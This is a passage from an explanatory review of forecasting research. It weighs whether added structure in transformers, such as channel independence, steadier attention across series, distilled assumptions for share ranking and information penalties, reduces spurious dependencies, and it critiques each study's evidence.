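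Added complexity did not consistently help. Across the three families and ten noisy curves, the Minimal version had the lowest error 11 times, the Standard version nine times and the Full version ten times. The Full Autoformer was much worse on average than the Minimal one, with errors between 0.079 and 0.110. This may be due to its trend window rather than its extra layers, because it computes the trend over 25 steps instead of three, and the input windows were at most 20 steps long.

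Sparse attention did not protect Informer from noise either. The Minimal version, which uses full attention, had average errors between 0.070 and 0.096, while the Standard version, which uses sparse attention, had errors between 0.068 and 0.106. Forootani and Khosravi suggest that vectors of length 8 are too short to separate important tokens from unimportant ones once noise blurs the scores.

The PatchTST comparison hardly tests attention. According to their formulas, the Minimal and Standard versions both turn the whole window into a single token, so there are no other tokens to attend to. The two versions differ only in whether the vector added to that token is fixed or learned.

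The synthetic runs also include no plain linear forecaster. Since Autoformer sends the trend through a linear map, a linear model might have followed the climbing curves just as well without attention.

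## Does added structure help on real data?

Added structure can lower forecast error on real data, usually by a few percent. The gain depends on the data set, and researchers have rarely checked whether it comes from fewer spurious dependencies. Nobody knows the true dependencies in a real series, so most studies compare forecast errors or trading profits with and without the structure.

### Forecasting each series from its own past

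Channel-independent models, such as DLinear and PatchTST, make the strictest assumption about related series, which is that they don't matter. These models apply one shared function to the past of each series separately, whereas channel-dependent models can draw on the past of every series.

One reason to ignore other series is that n series have n(n − 1) possible links from one to another. The ETT data sets have 7 series and 42 possible links, Electricity has 321 series and 102,720 links, and Traffic has 862 series and 742,182 links. If none of the links in Electricity were real and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, about 5,100 would look significant. A network has as many opportunities to fit noise, although it doesn't run these tests.

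Links between series may also change over time. Zhang, Du and colleagues examined this in *EMAformer* (2026), which presents a transformer that attends across series. They computed the correlation between each pair of series within each day, then divided the standard deviation of the daily values by their mean. On ETTh2 this ratio was above 1 for 14 of the 21 pairs and reached 13.8 for one. They conclude that the links are too unstable for ordinary attention.

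The ratio also becomes large when two series are unrelated, because their mean correlation is then close to zero. Their daily correlations would still vary by about 0.2, since each is calculated from only 24 hourly values. If the mean were 0.02, the ratio would be 10. The largest ratios may therefore belong to unrelated pairs rather than to pairs whose relationship keeps changing.

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, tested the assumption by building four forecasters in two versions, with and without mixing across series. They removed the part of TSMixer that mixes series, and they changed PatchTST so that attention runs over the patches of all series. They used validation error to tune the lookback window and other settings separately for each model, data set and horizon.

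The table shows how often each version had the lower squared error. The seven standard data sets are the four ETT sets, Weather, Electricity and Traffic. The six chaotic systems are simulations, such as a double pendulum, in which known equations link the variables.

| Model | Standard data, own past | Standard data, all series | Chaotic systems, own past | Chaotic systems, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
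| PatchTST | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Crossformer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| TimeMixer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

In three of the comparisons on standard data, one version won because the other ran out of memory. The results for TSMixer are easier to interpret. Mixing series raised its error by 2% to 6% on the standard data sets and lowered it by 1% to 16% on the chaotic systems.

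Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that channel independence does best on the standard benchmarks largely because the series in them have weak links and simple patterns. They measured these links with Granger causality tests on linear forecasts, in which an unrelated series gives an F-score of about 1. With 30 lags, the average F-score was 2.5 on the standard data and 335 on the chaotic systems.

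With 192 lags, the score on the standard data fell to 1.2, and the share of significant links fell from 61% to 27%. Abdelmalak and colleagues take this as a sign that other series matter less when the window is long. But they used only the first 1,000 steps of each data set, so the 192-lag test estimates 385 coefficients from 808 observations. With so little data per coefficient, the test would miss many weak but real links.

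The benchmarks may also be more typical than the word "artefact" implies. Abdelmalak and colleagues ran the same test on 40 data sets from the Monash collection, a public archive of real series, and only six had an average F-score above 10, so strong links seem uncommon in such archives. The chaotic simulations are unusual, partly because they contain no measurement noise to hide a link.

Even on the chaotic systems, models could achieve much of their accuracy without reading the series together. Crossformer had the best average rank of the ten models, and the version of it that reads one series at a time came second, with errors that differed by 0.2% to 9%. In a deterministic system each variable reacts to the others, so its own past already contains information about them.

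*A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* reaches a similar view with different methods. It combines tests on synthetic data with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Dependencies within each series accounted for most of the accuracy on the benchmarks, and dependencies between series added little. The paper attributes much of this to the benchmark series being stationary and depending mainly on their own past.

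### The length of the window

Comparisons of the two designs also depend on the lookback window. Many papers fix it at 96 steps, which puts channel-independent models at a disadvantage. When Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the window, these models did best with 96 steps in only 11% of cases, and usually with 336 or 720. Channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. Tuning the window therefore strengthened the case for channel independence on the standard data.

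Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that researchers cannot explain their own results because they overlook basic design choices and how these interact. For example, the best window length depends on whether the model also uses other series.

Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that a long window gives a channel-dependent model more noise from other series, so the model has trouble separating true dependencies from spurious ones. This is plausible, but they measured forecast error and the links in the data, not what the trained models relied on. Ordinary overfitting within each series could produce the same preference for short windows.

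A channel-independent model cannot rely on a spurious link between series, because it forecasts each series only from that series' own past. Comparing forecast errors cannot guarantee this. But the model can still rely on the wrong lags within a series, and it cannot use real links between series.

### Steadier attention between series

EMAformer keeps attention across series and tries to make it more stable. It starts from iTransformer and adds three learned vectors to each series' token:

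- a vector for the series, which is the same in every window
- a vector for the position in a daily or weekly cycle, which all series share
- a vector for each combination of series and position

The first vector gives attention a fixed description of each series to compare, so its weights depend less on the latest fluctuations. The third needs a table of 144,816 vectors to cover 862 road detectors over a weekly cycle of 168 hours, and each vector is trained on about 73 weeks of data.

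On twelve data sets, EMAformer's squared error was on average 2.7% lower than the best rival's, and its absolute error was 5.2% lower. Zhang and colleagues trained it to minimise absolute error, which may explain why that measure improved more. Every model used a window of 96 steps, so the comparison has the weakness that Abdelmalak and colleagues describe. The table compares the squared errors of EMAformer, PatchTST with the same window, and PatchTST with a tuned window, averaged over four horizons.

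| Data set | PatchTST, 96 steps | EMAformer, 96 steps | PatchTST, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.469 | 0.432 | 0.422 |
| ETTh2 | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.365 |
| ETTm1 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.281 | 0.271 | 0.258 |
| Weather | 0.259 | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Electricity | 0.205 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Traffic | 0.481 | 0.430 | 0.388 |

The tuned PatchTST, which ignores all links between series, had a lower error than EMAformer on five of the seven data sets. The tuned figures come from Abdelmalak and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues, so the conditions differ. Abdelmalak and colleagues also copied the PatchTST results on Electricity and Traffic from another paper. Their Traffic figures for PatchTST and TimeMixer are identical at all four horizons, which suggests a copying error. Much of EMAformer's advantage over PatchTST at 96 steps seems to disappear once PatchTST has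 a longer window, though EMAformer might improve with a longer window too. In *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?*, Moretti, Cini and colleagues (2025) complain that contradictory results make it hard to tell which components matter, and this comparison is an example.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how widely attention spreads. In the version without the extra vectors, the attention weights on ETTh1 had an entropy of 2.36 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about five of the seven series. Adding the vector for each series cut this to 1.90 bits, equivalent to fewer than four series. They interpret the change as attention focusing on the relevant series, but entropy measures only concentration, so it would also be low if attention were concentrated on the wrong series.

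Another of their tests suggests a different source for the gains. They replaced each input window with its mean, leaving the model only what it had stored about each series and the time in the cycle. The error rose, but on four data sets the model still matched or beat some older forecasters that saw the full window. The added vectors therefore seem to store a typical daily profile for each series, which would lower the error even if the links between series were as unstable as before.

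Removing the transformer and keeping only the output network raised the error on every data set in that comparison, so the transformer contributed something. However, Zhang and colleagues did not retune the smaller network. Fore and colleagues shuffled the attention weights between series in Chronos-2, but Zhang and colleagues did not run this test on EMAformer, so it remains unclear whether EMAformer attends to the right series.

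### Three assumptions about share prices

Financial data are a harder test because the signal is weaker and relationships change more often. Den and Vincent (2026), in *Integrating Inductive Biases in Transformers via Distillation for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, tested three assumptions on shares. Den and two co-authors work at SinoPac Holdings, a financial company in Taipei.

Their models read 20 days of prices, trading volumes and moving averages for each stock, and rank the stocks by expected return over a trading week. A portfolio then buys the highest-ranked stocks. The stocks come from two Chinese indices (CSI300 and CSI500), Japan's Nikkei 225 and the US S&P 500. The training data cover 2008 to 2019, the validation data cover 2020, and the test data cover 2021 to 2024.

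Den and Vincent built most of the assumptions into the attention formula by adding two tables to the scores:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M + B)V

M is 0 where one day may attend to another and minus infinity where it may not. B raises or lowers the remaining scores. Both tables are zero in the plain transformer.

For causality, M lets each day attend only to itself and earlier days. In a plain transformer, Monday's token can also attend to Thursday's. This does not leak the future, because both days are over when the model makes its forecast. Den and Vincent also built the reverse mask, in which days attend only to later days in the window. They count both masks as versions of causality.

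For locality, B subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between two days. With a slope of 1/4, the attention score of a day ten days away drops by 2.5, which multiplies its weight relative to the current day by 0.08. With a slope of 1/256, the factor is 0.96. Each of the four attention heads has its own slope, so some heads give recent days much more weight than distant ones, while others weight them almost equally. A second version of locality uses overlapping patches of two days.

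For periodicity, B depends on how far the gap between two days is from a whole cycle of 5, 10, 15 or 20 trading days. The printed formula adds this distance to the score, which would favour the days furthest from a whole cycle, so it probably lacks a minus sign. Another version learns a separate adjustment for each gap.

Most of these tables are fixed in advance, whereas sparse attention chooses its links from the learned scores. The table gives the yearly Sharpe ratios. The merged models combine two assumptions in one network, and the ensembles combine forecasts from separate networks.

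| Model | CSI300 | CSI500 | Nikkei 225 | S&P 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.915 | 1.662 | 0.774 | 1.297 | 1.162 |
| Causality | 1.032 | 1.510 | 0.841 | 1.261 | 1.161 |
| Locality | 0.972 | 1.477 | 0.695 | 1.283 | 1.107 |
| Periodicity | 1.056 | 1.496 | 0.693 | 1.234 | 1.120 |
| Causality and locality, merged | 1.023 | 1.502 | 0.781 | 1.288 | 1.149 |
| Causality and periodicity, merged | 0.927 | 1.520 | 0.811 | 1.370 | 1.157 |
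| Causality and locality, ensemble | 1.115 | 1.612 | 0.747 | 1.442 | 1.229 |
| Causality and periodicity, ensemble | 1.125 | 1.598 | 0.773 | 1.410 | 1.227 |

No single assumption beat the plain transformer on average. All three helped on the CSI300 but hurt on the CSI500 and the S&P 500. The ensembles had the highest averages, but they beat the plain transformer only on the CSI300 and the S&P 500 and did slightly worse in the other two markets.

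Den and Vincent report a "merging penalty", meaning that a merged model consistently does worse than the best single-assumption model. Their results on the CSI300 and the Nikkei fit this claim. On the CSI500, one merged model scored 1.520, above the best single-assumption model (1.510). On the S&P 500, both merged models (1.288 and 1.370) beat the best single-assumption model (1.283). The penalty appears in five of the eight comparisons.

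Chance could account for most of these differences. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from four years of returns has a standard error of about 0.5. Two strategies that trade the same stocks share much of that error. If their returns have a correlation of 0.83, the difference between their ratios has a standard error of about 0.29, which is larger than any model's difference from the plain transformer in any market. Averaging over five random starts, as Den and Vincent did, reduces the randomness from training but not from market returns.

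### Combining the assumptions through training

Den and Vincent's own method, TIPS, trains seven teacher transformers, two for each assumption and one plain. It then uses knowledge distillation to train an eighth transformer, the student, to imitate their combined ranking. The student has ordinary attention with no masks, so the assumptions affect it only through the targets it learns from.

To build the targets, TIPS averages the seven teachers' scores for each stock, divides by a number τ called the temperature, and applies a softmax across the stocks. A low temperature sharpens the differences. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the top stock's share from 0.67 to 0.87. TIPS then mixes each target p with an even spread over all S stocks:

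p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε/S

This label smoothing keeps the student from matching the teachers' most confident outputs too closely. The student's training never uses the actual returns. TIPS then averages the student's weights over the last few rounds of training, which tends to give a flatter minimum.

The next table compares TIPS with some of its rivals. The classical ensemble combines five networks, including the plain transformer and Mamba.

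| Model | CSI300 | CSI500 | Nikkei 225 | S&P 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.915 | 1.662 | 0.774 | 1.297 | 1.162 |
| Mamba | 0.648 | 0.842 | 0.972 | 1.834 | 1.074 |
| Classical ensemble | 1.061 | 1.667 | 0.922 | 1.692 | 1.336 |
| Seven teachers combined | 1.152 | 1.883 | 0.902 | 1.665 | 1.401 |
| TIPS | 1.343 | 2.010 | 0.958 | 1.506 | 1.454 |

TIPS had the best average Sharpe ratio, 9% above the classical ensemble, and used 38% of the computation to make its forecasts. Its average yearly return was 91%, compared with 59% for the ensemble. But it led only in the two Chinese markets. On the S&P 500 it did worse than Mamba, the classical ensemble and its own teachers.

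The combination of assumptions seems to matter less than the distillation. When Den and Vincent used only the causality teachers, the student's average Sharpe ratio was 1.451, compared with 1.454 for all seven teachers. It was 1.355 with only the locality teachers and 1.326 with only the periodicity teachers. Locality and periodicity therefore added almost nothing to causality, and the causality group includes a mask that runs backwards in time. A control student distilled from several plain transformers with different random starts would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

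The size of the profits is another reason for caution. TIPS earned 191% a year on the S&P 500 with a Sharpe ratio of 1.506, which implies a volatility of about 127%. A portfolio of large companies is rarely that volatile, so a few extreme stocks or errors in the data may dominate the result. Rahimikia and colleagues' finance-trained Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.82 among the largest US stocks, although it traded differently. The main results also leave out trading costs. Replacing the whole portfolio every week at a cost of 0.2% each time would take away about 10% a year, or two-fifths of TIPS's 26% return in Japan.

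Den and Vincent also compared TIPS with older forecasters built for general time series. PatchTST averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.734 and DLinear 0.583, both far below the plain transformer. This suggests that structure designed for seasonal data transfers poorly to shares. However, Den and Vincent took the models' settings from several sources and trained the general forecasters at a tenth of the classical networks' learning rate, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

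### Does TIPS switch between assumptions?

Den and Vincent argue that TIPS uses different assumptions in different market conditions. To test this, they described each model's portfolio by the recent price patterns of the stocks it held, then measured how similar TIPS was to five classical networks on profitable and unprofitable days. In all four markets, TIPS resembled the GRU, a recurrent network, more closely on profitable days than on unprofitable ones. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 were statistically significant.

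The similarity could also arise without any switching. Two models both make money when they hold the stocks that rise, and these stocks may have had similar price patterns. The portfolios would then look more alike on good days even if neither model changed how it worked. A direct test would hide or alter particular days in the input and check whether the student's reliance on them changes with market conditions.

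TIPS offers evidence about profits and portfolios, but not about spurious dependencies. A model that relies on a relationship that ended before 2021 would do worse in the later test period. However, a Sharpe ratio cannot distinguish that failure from bad luck or show which assumption let a model avoid it.

### Structure inside pre-trained forecasters

The settings of large pre-trained forecasters also build in assumptions, even when developers chose those settings for other reasons. Yu and colleagues group these implicit biases into three classes, covering how the model handles time, numerical values and uncertainty. They mostly compare Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, two Amazon models that share a transformer design and are similar in size and training data.

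The bias about time comes from patches. They favour slow movements and can also disrupt a cycle whose length isn't a multiple of the patch length. With hourly data and patches of 16 values, a daily cycle lines up with the patches only every 48 hours, so the closest earlier patch covering the same hours of the day is from two days before. Yu and colleagues searched 10,000 series from Chronos's training data for the earlier stretch that best matched each series' last 64 values, and the matches were worse with larger patches.

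The preference for slow movements helps on noisy data, but a cycle that clashes with the patch length can offset that gain. Yu and colleagues found that models that let every position attend in both directions preserved cycles better. In one version of Chronos-Bolt, an extra token that gathers information about the whole window disturbed cycles.

A model's bias about values comes from how it represents numbers. Chronos sorts values into 4,096 bins and gives each bin its own learned vector, as a language model does with words. If a bin boundary lies at 1, Chronos gives 0.999 and 1.001 separate vectors and has to learn from data that they are close. Chronos-Bolt instead uses a small network that maps nearby values to nearby vectors.

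A continuous map suits series in which the size of a change matters, because it preserves the distances between values. Binning makes a model treat small and large patterns more alike and rely more on local detail, which should help when a small fluctuation on top of a large one carries information. However, the model must then learn how neighbouring values relate, which a continuous map provides from the start.

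The bias about uncertainty comes from the training objective. Suppose a system will settle at +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error forecasts 0, where the system will never settle, and has an expected squared error of 1. A model that picks one of the two states at random always forecasts a possible outcome, but its expected squared error is 2.

Chronos is trained to predict a probability for each bin, so it can represent both states, which helps with chaotic systems that jump between distinct regions. TimesFM is trained on squared error, which suits tasks that score the average error. Chronos-Bolt learns quantiles, and its forecasts also move towards the middle when the outcome is uncertain. This should usually help with daily share returns, where the best forecast is close to zero.

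The three biases can work against one another, as Yu and colleagues show with outliers. Patches tend to hide a brief spike because it is only one value among many. Sorting values into bins also dampens it, but Chronos's training objective makes the model more likely to forecast extreme values. Hiding the spike is useful if it comes from a faulty sensor, but if it is the first sign of a real change, the model loses the most important value in the window.

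Amazon developed Chronos-Bolt to improve on Chronos, and results on standard benchmarks supported the changes. Yu and colleagues therefore found it surprising that, in Zhang and Gilpin's tests, Chronos forecast chaotic systems better than other foundation models, including Chronos-Bolt. That result doesn't show the cause, because the two models differ in patching, representation of values and training objective. Yu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of one choice by comparing Chronos-Bolt models with different patch sizes.

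Beyond measuring the final error, these experiments show which parts of a known signal a model reproduces and how its internal vectors arrange slow and fast patterns. A preference for slow movements becomes a spurious dependency only when it leads a model to extend a pattern that does not continue, as zero-shot Chronos seems to have done with daily stock returns.

### Penalising what a model remembers

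A more direct approach is to penalise a model for storing information that it doesn't need. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models*, apply this to a network based on Mamba, which reads a series step by step and keeps a running summary of the past. Training minimises

forecast error + λ · I(past; summary)

where I is the mutual information between the past inputs and the summary. The exact value is too hard to compute, so a second network helps to estimate an upper limit. With a larger λ, the model keeps less of the past unless it improves the forecast.

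The best penalty strength λ was 0.5 on Weather, 2 on ETTh1 and 100 on ETTm2, and on ETTh1 it grew with the forecast horizon. Wang and colleagues then added sudden spikes to the test inputs. On ETTm2, the spikes raised the error nearly three times as much without the penalty as with λ = 100, which also gave the lowest error on clean data. On ETTm1, λ = 100 protected best against the spikes, but the error on clean data was lower at λ = 2.

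This comes closer than the other studies to measuring reliance on irrelevant input, because the spikes are known to carry no information about the future. Resistance to spikes doesn't by itself show that a model forecasts well, since a model that ignored the past entirely would also be unaffected by them. The result on ETTm2 is more convincing because the penalty also lowered the ordinary error.

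Wang and colleagues also prove that the ideal summary is nearly unaffected by disturbances unrelated to the future. The proof assumes that the forecast error can approach zero, which is impossible with noisy data because even the best possible forecast cannot predict the noise.

Spikes are also easier to discard than most spurious dependencies, because they never helped the model during training. In the town that switched from electric heating to air conditioning, cold weather predicted high demand well throughout the training years. A model trained with the penalty would have kept that relationship, since dropping it would have raised the training error.
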